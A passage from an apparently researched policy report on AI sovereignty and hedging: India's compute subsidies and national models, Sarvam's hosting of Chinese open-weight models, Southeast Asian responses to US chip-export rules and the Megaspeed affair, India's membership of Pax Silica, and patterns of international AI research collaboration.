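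The government also publishes counts like these outside the summit. In August it reported 20 selected foundation models, 237 projects with subsidised computing, 62 prototypes, 20 deployed solutions and 58 approved centres of excellence, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). It also reported about 9.3 million approved chip-hours. Dividing the subsidies that ThePrint counted two months later by those hours gives nearly 1,400 rupees an hour, about twenty times what users pay, so the two figures can't both cover the whole programme.

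A strategy based on use has to count users. UPI's 20 billion transactions a month show that the payment system is useful, because people make them to buy things they want, but a pledge or a prototype may change nothing. Better measures would be how many clinics still use a screening tool after a year and whether it finds cancers earlier. The Economic Survey gives examples closer to this, including a trading network for 1.8 million farmers and a system that monitors learning in 18 classrooms. It credits both with benefits, but only the trading network is at all large for a country of India's size.

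### Whether India should train its own frontier models

People who want India to build frontier models argue roughly as follows:

1. AI will become part of India's services, factories, power grids and defence.
2. A foreign supplier or its government can withdraw the models, raise the price or change how they behave.
3. India couldn't replace them quickly enough.
4. Engineers learn to train large models only by training them.
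5. India can get close to the frontier with the money and chips it can realistically obtain.

In November 2026, Vivek Raghavan, a co-founder of the Bengaluru company Sarvam, warned that foreign AI could make India a digital colony and called for voice-first AI in Indian languages, according to Business Standard's *Foreign AI models can turn India into a digital colony* (2026). Pant (2026), in *The Great AI Race*, similarly presents the choice as one between writing the code and living by it. Pant admits, however, that India cannot match American or Chinese investment and recommends "not imitation but calibration".

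The opposing argument has four premises:

1. Most of the economic gain from AI comes from using it in ordinary work.
2. Ordinary work rarely needs the best model.
3. Several suppliers will go on competing, and some will publish their weights.
4. Frontier training would take money, power and water from better uses.

Nandan Nilekani, who led the creation of Aadhaar and co-founded the software company Infosys, is the best-known advocate of this view. He has said that India should leave the giant models to Silicon Valley and build on top of them. At the summit, where Infosys and Anthropic had just announced a partnership, he called diffusion "a different ballgame".

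India's state-backed models are far from the frontier. In April 2025 the government chose Sarvam to build a national model. A month later the company disappointed people who had expected something Indian by releasing a 24-billion-parameter model adapted from one by the French company Mistral. By February 2026 Sarvam had trained a 105-billion-parameter model from scratch. Kanchwala reports in *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model* that an upgraded version came out in November at 25 rupees per million output tokens, and that Sarvam says it performs about as well as Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Training its own model was real progress for Sarvam, and the price is low. But even by the company's account, the model only matches a cheap one from Google's previous generation, and China's Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 27 times as many parameters.

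Other projects are further from their goals. BharatGen, a group led by the Indian Institute of Technology in Bombay, received the largest allocation, 988.6 crore rupees, for a model of up to one trillion parameters, according to Entrepreneur India's *India Expands AI Mission with 12 LLM Builders*. The model it presented at the summit had 17 billion parameters. Fractal Analytics received 34.58 crore rupees for a reasoning model of up to 70 billion parameters. South Korea plans to put $3.5 billion of public money into a single frontier project, almost three times the IndiaAI Mission's entire five-year budget, and even that may not be enough to stay close to the leading models.

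The premise that India can afford to get close is therefore the weakest part of the case for building. Supporters can reply that India has barely tried, since the mission has spent so little, and that DeepSeek surprised people who thought only American giants could build advanced models. But DeepSeek had a hedge fund's money, years of earlier experiments and a pool of Chinese researchers who wanted to stay at home. *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* (Suri, 2025) finds that nearly all of India's top AI researchers left the country in 2019, and that by 2022 almost a fifth stayed. Suri argues that India has focused too much on chips and too little on researchers and data. Sarvam has had to train its models partly on synthetic text because it couldn't get enough good material in Indian languages.

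The builders have a stronger argument about learning by doing. Sarvam went from adapting a foreign model to training a larger one of its own in less than a year. Even the finance ministry's economists, who oppose making frontier models the centre of the strategy, expect attempts to build them to produce valuable know-how. If India ever needed a frontier model urgently, it would be much better off with a few hundred people who had already trained large models, but they wouldn't necessarily have to gain that experience on frontier models.

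### Sarvam's Chinese models

Sarvam began selling access to Chinese models in the same week as Raghavan's warning about a digital colony. Developers using its new service, Token Factory, pick a model, send requests to Sarvam and pay for the amount of text processed. The catalogue includes Sarvam's own model, Google's open-weight Gemma and models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.AI, all running on machines in India, according to Business Standard's *Explained* (2026).

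Critics online asked why Sarvam, which had taken public money to make India independent, was selling DeepSeek. Business Standard's *Sarvam faces backlash for offering Chinese AI models on its platform* (2026) reports the founders' reply that private investors had paid for the chips involved and that the revenue would help pay for Indian models. S. Krishnan, the IT ministry's top civil servant, also saw no misuse of public support, though Webindia123's *Sarvam did not misuse IndiaAI Mission support over Chinese model row* (2026) shows that he relied on "what Sarvam has told us" and users' experience, not an audit. He added that government departments also run open-weight models, to keep data in the country. South Korea had removed Naver from its national contest for using a single Chinese component, but India's government still supports Sarvam, which is now working on a trillion-parameter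 model.

The episode is awkward for Sarvam's rhetoric, but it is also the best evidence so far on whether India could replace a model it lost access to. About two weeks after Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, an Indian company was offering the model from Indian data centres. If American suppliers cut India off, its companies could switch to a model about three months behind the best, provided they had tested it beforehand and had enough chips. This considerably weakens the claim that India is helpless without its own frontier model.

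Customers evidently care more about a model's price and quality than about where it was trained. Sarvam said it was already processing more than 450 billion tokens a day on one DeepSeek model. Pratyush Kumar, a Sarvam co-founder, puts India's total consumption at a few trillion tokens a day, most of it imported. If "a few" means three and Sarvam's customers are mostly Indian, this one Chinese model running on Indian machines supplies about 15 percent of the country's use.

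But the same evidence also weakens the case for relying on open-weight models. Sarvam's catalogue will stay strong only as long as Chinese companies release their best models openly, and India's relations with China are bad enough that the Indian government might one day ban them. In early 2025 India's finance ministry told its staff not to use ChatGPT or DeepSeek on office devices. A model that is three months behind overall can also be further behind on particular tasks. British and American evaluators found Kimi's predecessor far behind the best US models at hacking, so an Indian bank that had to defend itself with open-weight models might be badly outmatched.

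Local hosting also protects data less than Krishnan's remark suggests. It keeps prompts and answers off DeepSeek's servers, but the Indian host still has them. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan report that underground marketplaces now sell prompts and answers stolen from AI hosting companies, some of them containing passwords and maps of banks' internal networks. They want India to develop security standards and a market of companies that test such hosts, and they ask why hundreds of start-ups aren't already trying. They also complain more broadly that the state picks a few champions and neglects the industry around them.

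Current spending fits neither argument well. Model builders receive more than four-fifths of the computing subsidy, which is too little to reach the frontier but leaves little for the researchers and small companies on whom the application strategy depends. *Early Lessons in the Pursuit of Sovereign AI* (Joshi, 2026) recommends accepting some dependence and managing it. Its example is a supercomputer that the Emirati group G42 has agreed to set up in India with Emirati money and American chips, under Indian data rules. India would gain computing power without paying for it, but the US government could still refuse to license the chips, and G42 would have a say in who uses the machine.

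For now, India would be better protected by keeping tested open-weight models on Indian hardware and maintaining a few teams that can train large models than by having a national model billed as frontier-level. Sarvam's trillion-parameter model could change that judgement. If it were only a few months behind the best open-weight models and Indian companies chose it over DeepSeek, the builders' claim that India can afford to compete would look much stronger.

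## How Southeast Asian governments deal with two suppliers

India's Sarvam rents out Google's open-weight model alongside DeepSeek's, so its customers can switch to the other if one becomes unavailable. Southeast Asian governments have long run their foreign policy in much the same way. *Generative AI Policy and Governance Considerations for Health Security in Southeast Asia* (Burns, 2024) describes them as taking a middle course between the United States and China to preserve their autonomy. This is usually called hedging, which means keeping ties with two rival powers so that neither can impose its terms.

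A neutral state takes no side in a dispute and need not buy from either party. A hedging state may take sides on particular questions but maintains relations with both powers. An aligned state commits itself to one power and accepts limits on its dealings with the other. A broker gains influence by linking two sides that have trouble dealing with each other directly. Malaysia hedges when it lets both Amazon and ByteDance use data centres in Johor. It would be a broker if Washington and Beijing both accepted Malaysian inspectors' reports on how the chips there were being used.

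### Whether states in the middle gain influence

Tran's *Brokerage in the Black Box* (January 2026) argues that some middle powers can turn the rivalry to their advantage. It studies South Korea, Singapore and India, which it calls "technological swing states" because they have real technical ability and can work with both sides. The label fits South Korea poorly, since it is a US treaty ally.

Tran starts from the problem that engineers often can't tell why an AI model gave a particular answer, even with full access to its weights. Tools that generate explanations can contradict each other, and companies and governments have commercial and military reasons for secrecy. Regulators therefore fall back on procedures such as audits and certificates, much as drug regulators approve medicines based on trial results without knowing exactly how the medicines work. If the United States and China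 can't check each other's AI systems, Tran reasons, a capable country that both trust could do some of the certifying and gain influence over the rules.

Tran compares case studies and traces how policy developed in each country, using the terms of network theory but not its measurements. South Korea delays commitments to keep its options open. Singapore practises "selective alignment", working with different partners on different tasks. India tries to shift the debate from security to development.

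The best evidence concerns South Korea. After Washington restricted chip-making equipment for China in 2022, Seoul obtained waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying their Chinese plants with American machines. But American officials could withdraw the waivers, and they cancelled the open-ended version in August 2025 and moved to yearly approvals. Tran also counts South Korea's top-tier status under Biden's chip quotas as part of Seoul's response to American threats in mid-2025, but Washington had already assigned that status in January.

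There is less evidence for brokerage. Tran reports that industry groups have adopted Singapore's 2019 framework for governing AI, but gives no case in which Washington or Beijing accepted a Singaporean audit in place of its own checks. Tran doesn't assume that the three governments planned these strategies, or that a central position in a network leads directly to leverage, and claims only that these countries are in a position where influence is possible.

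### Singapore's regional language model

Singapore's second national AI strategy, "AI for the Public Good, for Singapore and the World", was published in December 2023. It treats AI as a necessity for a small economy. Its goals include having 15,000 AI practitioners and making Singapore a useful international partner on AI, but not beating other countries.

SEA-LION, a family of language models for Southeast Asia from the state-funded programme AI Singapore, is a similarly modest project. Tan Kiat How, a senior minister of state, said in *Opening Remarks by SMS Tan Kiat How At SEA-LION Summit 2025* (2025) that it was "not a frontier model competing on the global leaderboards". SEA-LION is one of two models in a S$70 million programme (about $55 million). AI Singapore trained the earliest versions from scratch, but now takes an open-weight model from abroad and trains it further on Southeast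 Asian text.

In November 2025 AI Singapore used Alibaba's Qwen as its base model, and TechNode's *Singapore’s national AI program drops Meta model and switches to Alibaba’s Qwen* (2025) presented this as a move away from Meta. Language is a believable reason for the choice, since Qwen3-32B already covered 119 languages and dialects, while Meta's Llama 3.1 officially supported eight, of which only Thai was from Southeast Asia. Alibaba Cloud reports that the base model was then trained on more than 100 billion further tokens of Southeast Asian text, and quotes AI Singapore's Leslie Teo on making AI more representative of the region. The resulting model ranked first among open models under 200 billion parameters on a test of Southeast Asian languages, though AI Singapore ran the evaluation itself.

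Singapore uses both American and Chinese models rather than replacing one supplier with the other. By early 2026, SEA-LION had versions built on Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma, Qwen and Apertus, a Swiss public model, according to Thian's *What Singapore's SEA-LION teaches us about the makings of local-language AI*. Mark Pereira of AI Singapore calls this a "multi-architectural strategy" and plans to extend it. AI Singapore used Qwen again for a later model, described in its *Qwen SEA LION v4.5 27B IT*, which builds on Qwen3.6.

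This form of hedging takes little effort because AI Singapore's language data, tests and staff experience carry over from one base model to the next. Changing suppliers takes some computing time and a few months' work. But AI Singapore can't easily undo what a base model has already learned. Pereira points out that developers mostly do their safety training in English, so a harmful request in a Southeast Asian language may get through. His team has released a separate filter, SEA-Guard, to catch such requests.

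The choice of a base model reveals little about what ordinary people in the region use. Good figures on the split between American and Chinese models are scarce, partly because nobody can count how often people run a downloaded model on their own machines. Ng (2026) reports in *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, cited data from Anthropic and OpenAI that rank the country very highly for AI use per head. However, each company can count only its own customers.

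The ISEAS–Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore regularly asks officials, academics and business people across the region whether their country should choose China or the United States if it had to pick one. In 2024, 50.5 percent chose China, and in 2025, 52.3 percent chose the United States. Because opinion is so evenly divided, a government has little to gain at home from choosing a side.

### How chips reach Chinese companies through Malaysia

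Southeast Asian governments find it harder to hedge between the two suppliers on chips than on models. Chinese companies have gained access to restricted American chips through the region in two ways. Smugglers bring the chips in, mislabel them and send them on to China, which breaks export law. The companies also rent chips in local data centres. This was legal until Washington acted in November 2026, according to Garekar (2026), *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports*. Lawyers at Morrison Foerster caution that the new rule also makes contestable claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements.

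Data centres in Malaysia attracted nearly $100 billion of investment from 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Teoh (2026), in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, reports that they accounted for 43.9 percent of the investment the government approved in the first half of 2026, up from 0.4 percent in 2021. Teoh also cites an industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia lets its cloud partners do up to 49 percent of their business with Chinese customers, so Malaysia was close to the supplier's limit.

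Under American pressure, Malaysia introduced its own chip controls in July 2025. Anyone exporting a high-performance American AI chip, or moving one through the country, must now notify the trade ministry (MITI). Under MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller*, the company emails a form at least 30 days ahead, and officials decide whether it needs a permit. In its announcement, *Export, Transshipment and Transit of High-Performance AI Chips of US Origin* (2025), the ministry warned companies to comply with international obligations to avoid secondary sanctions, which penalize firms in third countries.

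The controls covered only chips leaving the country. Companies needed no licence to import chips, and data centres didn't have to disclose their customers. Malaysia gave Washington what it wanted on smuggling without restricting the rental business. It also avoided presenting the controls as a favour to the United States. The government cited security exceptions and a UN resolution against the spread of weapons of mass destruction in its notification to the World Trade Organization, *Malaysia #11044 (v.1)* (2026).

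Customs officers enforced the rule. In June 2026 they seized 72 servers worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur's airport, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport* (2026), whose title gives the value in Singapore dollars. Fortune's *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips* (2026) reported a later seizure. Both shipments are small compared with the more than $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips that Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, allegedly funnelled to Chinese firms through its regional subsidiaries (Ang, *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’*, 2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

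### November 2026

The Megaspeed affair became a scandal on 8 November, when ties between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a former Megaspeed executive became public. Huang resigned four days later. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, had been running Nvidia chips in Johor for Alibaba.

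Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, first saw no reason to investigate. He couldn't see which law applied if Speedmatrix used its chips in its own data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). He was probably right about Malaysian law. But on the same day he said the government was considering a law to monitor data centres and their chips, and a day later his ministry was checking with customs whether any chips had left the country.

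On 16 November Washington announced its new licence rule. The rule lists Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, and also covers large data centres that serve Chinese firms in any location. Morrison Foerster adds that data centres networked to work as a single unit count as one. An operator therefore can't stay under the limit by splitting a cluster between Johor and the Indonesian island of Batam. According to Garekar, the Commerce Department threatened wider trade restrictions on countries that tolerate evasion.

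Johari told operators two days later that they should comply. The government also asked Washington for clarification and planned to notify all 117 approved data-centre projects, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). Bankers had already told Teoh that about half of the financing deals for new projects were on hold. *‘Sudden chill amid a boom’* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud services attracted 123.5 billion ringgit (about $30 billion) in investment in the first nine months of the year.

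Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said on 1 December that Malaysia would accept the rule for American firms but not restrictions on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This defies Washington only slightly, because American firms are the ones it exempted from the licence and Anwar can't make Nvidia ship chips to anyone else. He can still refuse to police Chinese investors for Washington, and welcome them if they bring their own hardware.

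Singapore's case is a better test of Tran's theory, because the government has spent years building a reputation for reliable rules. Washington still put Singapore on the same list as Malaysia. Singapore's ministries replied that the country was a trusted hub under the rule of law and didn't condone companies using it to get around other countries' export controls. The home affairs ministry also complained that the FBI and the US Justice Department had done little to help with its investigation, despite repeated requests.

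Teo asked for "trusted access" for legitimate businesses, and by 18 November the two governments had agreed to follow up on how to arrange it, according to CNA's *Singapore, US agree to follow up on arrangements* (2026). Singapore's reputation hadn't kept it off the list, but did get it a quick hearing.

### Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines

Indonesia's national AI strategy of 2020 runs to 2045, when the country hopes to be rich. Its priorities are health, public administration, education, food and cities, and it contains little about great-power rivalry. An opinion article by Tuhu Nugraha, summarised in IANS's *India focusing on AI for good amid US-China rivalry*, extends Indonesia's old "free and active" foreign-policy doctrine to digital policy. The article gives the example of Sahabat-AI, an Indonesian model developed with the Indian company Tech Mahindra.

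Indonesian officials' actions are more informative than the doctrine. In July 2026 Indonesia signed the founding agreement of China's new AI organisation. Earlier that year, its officials had raided Megaspeed's Indonesian subsidiary as part of an inquiry requested by the FBI, and found server racks with no chips in them. The raid did not prevent the later signing, and it did not keep Indonesia off the US list. After the announcement, the government said only that it was reviewing the rule and consulting industry.

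Vietnam's government writes about outranking its neighbours in AI. Its 2021 strategy set a goal of ranking among the top four countries in Southeast Asia by 2030, and a Communist Party resolution in December 2024 raised that to the top three. The AI law that took effect in March 2026 classifies systems by risk and creates a fund for AI development. Vietnam's diplomacy is often compared to bamboo because it bends without breaking. Nugraha describes it as accepting Western investment while staying close to China. The government agreed with Nvidia in 2024 to open a research centre, and Vietnamese leaders have repeatedly asked Washington to remove the country from its lists of restricted destinations for technology.

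The Philippines has less room to hedge. It has had a defence treaty with the United States since 1951, and it has regular confrontations with Chinese ships in the South China Sea. Its outsourcing industry employs well over 1.5 million people, mostly serving American companies, so the country depends on the United States for customers as well as protection. Its AI roadmap, updated in 2024, concentrates on research and on productivity at home. The alliance hasn't brought privileged access to chips, since Biden's quotas would have applied to the Philippines too. But the country escaped the November list, probably because it has few large data centres for Chinese customers to rent.

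### What ASEAN leaves out

The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) adopted a voluntary Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. It sets out principles such as transparency, fairness, safety and accountability, and explains how companies can put them into practice. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026) describes the guide as a framework for organisations and governments, in a continent with no AI initiative of its own. A supplement on generative AI followed in 2025. Neither text takes a position on the US-China rivalry, export controls or whose models members should buy.

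ASEAN decides by consensus, and its members include both the Philippines and Laos, which signed the agreement on China's AI organisation. A guide that took sides would not have passed, so leaving the subject out made agreement possible. The guide is also the best example of Singaporean influence, since its practical chapters closely follow Singapore's 2019 framework. Tran's idea that a country can spread its rules by being useful fits relations between Singapore and its neighbours much better than relations between Washington and Beijing.

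The omission had consequences in November, when Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia faced the same American rule and each responded separately. A Thai vice minister said the country was "prepared" and would scrutinise data centres more closely, while Singapore negotiated for its own companies. Teo has talked of a "coalition of the willing" on AI safety, but the partners she named for reporting incidents were Norway and Finland.

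### How much bargaining power hedging gives

*Beware the hubris of an AI narrative* (Wong, 2025) argues that accounts of a two-country race neglect everyone else's agency, and that small and medium states can shape the agenda when they act together. The argument has some merit. Washington offers export packages largely because it fears that buyers will turn to China, and Alibaba gave AI Singapore technical help to get Qwen into a national project. A country already committed to either side would probably get fewer such offers.

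Sceptics reply that hedging lasts only as long as both suppliers permit it, and the evidence from chips supports them. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a national AI project on 3,000 Huawei chips, but the minister's office withdrew the remarks about a day later. The week before, the US Commerce Department had warned that using Huawei's AI chips anywhere in the world could breach American export rules. Huawei also can't make enough chips for China, let alone for Malaysian buyers, so governments gain little leverage by threatening to switch to it.

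Southeast Asian governments have more bargaining power over AI models than over chips. A government can switch models within months, and both it and its suppliers know this. The United States can change the terms for chips whenever it likes, and the region's governments adjust within days. Hedging was still reasonable, even in chips. It brought Malaysia five years of investment, and the buildings and power lines will remain if the Chinese tenants leave, although they will need other users.

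Companies and governments can comment on the American rule until 19 January 2027. If Washington then gives Singapore easier access and leaves Malaysia waiting for licences, Singapore will have benefited from building its reputation, roughly as Tran predicts.

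## Whether a US partner can stay neutral: India and Pax Silica

On 15 November 2026 Singapore and India signed a US-led declaration on protecting AI supply chains. The next day Washington put Singapore, but not India, on its list of countries that need a licence for advanced chips. The declaration came from Pax Silica, a group the United States founded in December 2025 to secure the materials, chips and data centres behind AI. India's government says it belongs to no camp, so its membership is a good test of whether a country can be an American technology partner and still deal with China on its own terms.

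### What the members have signed

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 12 December 2025 | The United States, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel sign the founding declaration |
| 20 February 2026 | India signs |
| 25 June 2026 | The European Commission signs for the EU; 35 countries sign a separate statement on AI opportunity |
| August 2026 | The founding declaration has 25 signatories |
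| 15 November 2026 | Ten members, including India, sign the San Francisco Declaration |

ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026), a timeline by a Washington think tank, counts seven founders and, by August, 25 signatories in total. NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential* also lists the Netherlands and the United Arab Emirates among the first signatories, and Taiwan, which makes the chips, only as a guest. By June the members included the Philippines, Germany, Qatar and Kazakhstan, according to The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026). Kazakhstan signed the founding agreement of China's AI organisation three weeks later, so membership in Pax Silica evidently doesn't stop a country from joining the rival organisation.

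The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and vague. Its signatories "encourage" joint work on everything from minerals to frontier models, and "intend" to strengthen economic and security cooperation. They "will endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology. The text has no penalties, deadlines, budget or procedure for disputes. The signatories complain of overcapacity and dumping, which Washington usually blames on China, but the text never mentions China. *Pax Silica*, a paper from the Elcano Royal Institute, a Spanish think tank, calls the declaration "a non-binding declaration of intent" that introduces no new chip policies.

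One passage could still matter in practice. The signatories see a need to cooperate in enforcing "our respective policies" to protect sensitive technologies from undue access. An American diplomat could quote that line when asking India for help against a Chinese company, but an Indian diplomat could point to the word "respective" and reply that India's policy is different.

The San Francisco Declaration is more specific about what to protect. It covers sensitive technologies, including know-how and production inputs, and critical infrastructure such as ports, power grids and communications networks. Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) reports that the declaration proposes five working groups and calls for stronger enforcement of national rules. Makhana Mornings' *India’s new AI supply-chain declaration reaches beyond the chip* (2026) points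 out that the declaration commits no investment to India, guarantees no access to controlled technology and bans no suppliers.

Neither text has much money behind it. In March 2026 the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, about a sixtieth of what Google plans to spend on its data centres in Andhra Pradesh. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) could not establish how much of that sum Congress had approved or the department had spent. The department also offered up to $50 million for a system to verify cargo, starting in Panama, but the programme's public listing gave its total funding as zero. Bean's *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica* suggests that the grouping needs concrete investments or purchase agreements by its first anniversary to be credible.

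The wording of the San Francisco Declaration may matter more to India than the money. Its signatories act "in this common cause as aligned partners", which is an odd phrase for a country that helped found the Non-Aligned Movement. Chinese state media treated the signatories as a bloc, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called them "an exclusive small circle" that was trying to exclude China.

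### India's entry after a bad year

India was not in Pax Silica's founding group, which looked like a snub in December 2025. Relations with Washington had deteriorated all year. President Trump said he had ended the fighting between India and Pakistan in May, but the Indian government denied that he had. In August he raised tariffs on most Indian goods to 50 percent, half of it as a penalty for buying Russian oil.

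Relations then improved quickly. In January 2026 the US ambassador, Sergio Gor, said that India would be invited to join Pax Silica, and in early February the two governments announced an interim trade deal. India signed the Pax Silica declaration on the last day of its AI summit, along with a bilateral India-US AI Opportunity Partnership. Raja Mohan writes that the partnership is meant to bring Indian companies into the American AI industry and relieve India's shortage of computing power.

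Two Indian analysts disagree about the purpose of Pax Silica, which India has joined. Raja Mohan describes it as a practical coalition to secure quartz, polysilicon and critical minerals, whose refining China dominates. In that case, India would be a contributor, with its own minerals and factories. Bhandari (2026) argues in *India Signs the Pax Silica* that the coalition was always about AI and serves to promote American technology exports, which would make India mainly a customer. By his count, the declaration mentions artificial intelligence seven times and semiconductors once. The declaration covers both purposes, but the American companies investing in India are mostly there to sell or run AI, so Bhandari's description fits events better so far.

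Raja Mohan sees the February agreements as a new technological compact based on shared interests. He argues that India needs American compute and research, and that the United States needs India's engineers, data and market. He is probably right that neither government acted out of sentiment, given how badly they had got on a few months before. But they don't depend on each other equally. An Indian company that loses access to chips has a problem within months, whereas the United States would feel the loss of Indian cooperation over years.

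### Autonomy and neutrality are different things

Strategic autonomy means working with rival powers without binding oneself to either. It grew out of nonalignment, India's Cold War policy of staying outside the American and Soviet blocs, but allows much closer partnerships. India belongs to the Quad with the United States and to BRICS with China, and it buys weapons from Russia, France and America. Unlike a neutral country, India often takes sides, but it wants to decide for itself when to do so.

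This makes it hard to say what would count as losing autonomy. A better test than whether India signs a declaration or buys American technology is whether it can refuse an important American request, and how much refusing would hurt it. India can ignore a non-binding declaration, and if buying American technology counted as losing autonomy, almost no country would be autonomous.

The dispute over Russian oil offers partial evidence of whether India can stay neutral. Washington wanted India to stop buying the oil, but Indian refiners continued for months despite US tariffs. Trump lifted the penalty in February 2026, saying that Prime Minister Modi had agreed to stop the purchases. India was able to refuse the US demand, but the tariffs hurt its exporters badly, and the government ended up negotiating over the purchases.

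### Rhodium Group's case against neutrality

Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, by Ankit Tiwari and Reva Goujon (October 2026), is the most direct challenge to India's position. It uses India's data-centre boom as evidence that a country which hosts foreign compute, runs foreign models and sells AI services to foreign companies "cannot be neutral in this geopolitical climate".

In the year to October 2026, companies committed to invest more than $300 billion, to be spent over a longer period. Land and construction are cheap, and Mumbai is the second-cheapest of the world's major data-centre hubs to build in, after Shanghai. State governments offer concessions on land, power and duties. In its February 2026 budget, the national government granted a 20-year tax holiday to foreign cloud companies that serve customers worldwide from Indian data centres. Rhodium Group expects India's operating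 capacity to at least triple in three years.

India has about 1,575 megawatts of installed capacity, and the rating agency Crisil projects five times as much by March 2030, according to EconoTimes' *India Could Gain From U.S. AI Spending Cooldown, Mittal Says* (2026). That would be nearly 8 gigawatts, about a seventh of what the United States has now.

Promises of this kind also tend to shrink. A typical project needs 30 to 40 separate approvals, and in the second quarter of 2026 the grid couldn't carry 11 percent of India's solar power. The Core reports that the Adani Group, an Indian company, has made one of the biggest pledges, $100 billion by 2035. The three American companies have promised about $45 billion in total, with $17.5 billion from Microsoft, $15 billion from Google and $12.7 billion from Amazon. A large part of the boom may therefore belong to Indian owners, even if they rent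 the space to Americans.

Rhodium Group finds that India's existing compute is badly underused at home despite subsidised prices, and concludes that the new data centres will mostly serve customers abroad. Yet in March Bhandari called computing power India's main constraint, and the finance ministry's economists had also treated chips as the lasting obstacle. Both views can be right, because training a large model takes thousands of new chips in one place, which few Indian companies can get. Running finished models takes ordinary capacity, and Indian companies may not yet have enough paying customers to use it.

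Of the three activities that Rhodium Group names, hosting is the best evidence against neutrality. Plenty of neutral countries have hosted foreign banks and factories, but AI chips remain subject to American export rules after delivery, including rules on which nationalities may use them. If a country hosts many of these chips, American law about Chinese customers applies on its own soil, which no neutral government would want.

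Running foreign models is weaker evidence of alignment with the United States, because some of those models are Chinese. The service trade falls in between. India's IT companies earn well over half of their export income from American clients, who will often insist on American models, but they are free to install a Chinese model for a client in Brazil or Indonesia. Rhodium Group expects India's IT sector to carry American AI into countries where American companies have little reach. That would make India more useful to Washington and give it more bargaining power.

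The argument against neutrality succeeds, but India's policy is strategic autonomy, and the three activities don't show whether India could refuse a request. Rhodium Group writes that India's alignment will depend partly on what Washington offers. It expects New Delhi to insist on reliable access to frontier models, stable tariffs and a serious role in manufacturing.

### What India can use in return

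Supporters of closer ties think India is in a strong position. In *A US-India Partnership for the AI Age*, Bajraktari and Jaishankar (2026) call India "a strategic multiplier" rather than a junior partner, citing the more than 1.25 million AI workers it is expected to have by 2027 and data from almost 1.5 billion people. Ylli Bajraktari has long favoured this policy; he used to run the US commission that proposed a technology alliance with India in 2021. Their claim that only India can provide the talent and data America needs is too strong, since American companies reached the AI frontier without a partnership agreement with India. India's market gives it more leverage, because no other democracy could offer American AI companies as many users if India were closed to them.

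Hosting data centres also gives India some leverage, which grows once they are built. A company choosing a site can threaten to go to Malaysia instead, but it can't move a finished data centre, and India controls the electricity, the land and the rules on data. Rhodium Group expects state governments to demand new terms when the promised jobs fail to appear. India's leverage is weakened because chips go out of date within about five years, and the owner needs Washington's consent to keep importing new ones.

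Chinese open-weight models are India's other protection. The opinion article *Let's make China work for us, securely* (2026) argues that they may leave India more sovereign than American models do, because a company under US jurisdiction processes every query sent to Claude or ChatGPT. This is a good argument about models, and Sarvam has shown that the switch is practical. But the Indian machines mostly contain Nvidia chips, so India can hedge against American models with Chinese ones only while it stays on good enough terms with Washington to buy the hardware. The article's headline also pairs domestic compute with "keeping good terms with US".

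China also has leverage over India, which needs Chinese parts, machines and minerals to build the factories it wants to replace Chinese ones. In 2025 Beijing held up exports of rare-earth magnets, which Indian carmakers use in electric motors, and Rhodium Group thinks Beijing has room to go further. This dependence gives India little autonomy, because it leaves India exposed to pressure from Beijing as well as Washington, though people sometimes cite it as proof that India isn't really in the American camp. Pax Silica is supposed to reduce the dependence on China, but new refineries take years to build.

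### What research papers show about alignment

Treaties and investment plans record what governments and companies decide, but researchers choose many of their own partners, so their papers offer another way to measure which way a country leans. Gallo, Di Clemente and Lengyel (2026), in *Polarization and Integration in Global AI Research*, examined 1,992,760 AI papers published between 1990 and 2021 and 1.2 million other papers that cite them.

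Raw counts would mislead, because large countries work with everyone. The study therefore asks whether two countries write together, or cite each other, more than their overall activity would predict. For every year it generated 500 random networks in which each country kept, on average, its number of partners and its total number of joint papers or citations. It then calculated

z = (observed number − expected number) / standard deviation,

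where the expected number is the average over the random networks and the standard deviation measures how much they vary. If the random networks average 100 joint papers for two countries, with a standard deviation of 15, and the countries really wrote 160, then z is 4. The study treats anything above 2 as a significant tie.

Between 2017 and 2021 the United States had significant ties in joint research with 46 countries and China with 17, but they had no such tie with each other. Over the two decades from 2000, India moved closer to China and away from the United States on both joint papers and citations. India and the United States still collaborated more than chance would predict in 2017 to 2021, so their relationship had weakened from very close to fairly close. Two alternative ways of building the study's random comparison networks supported its findings.

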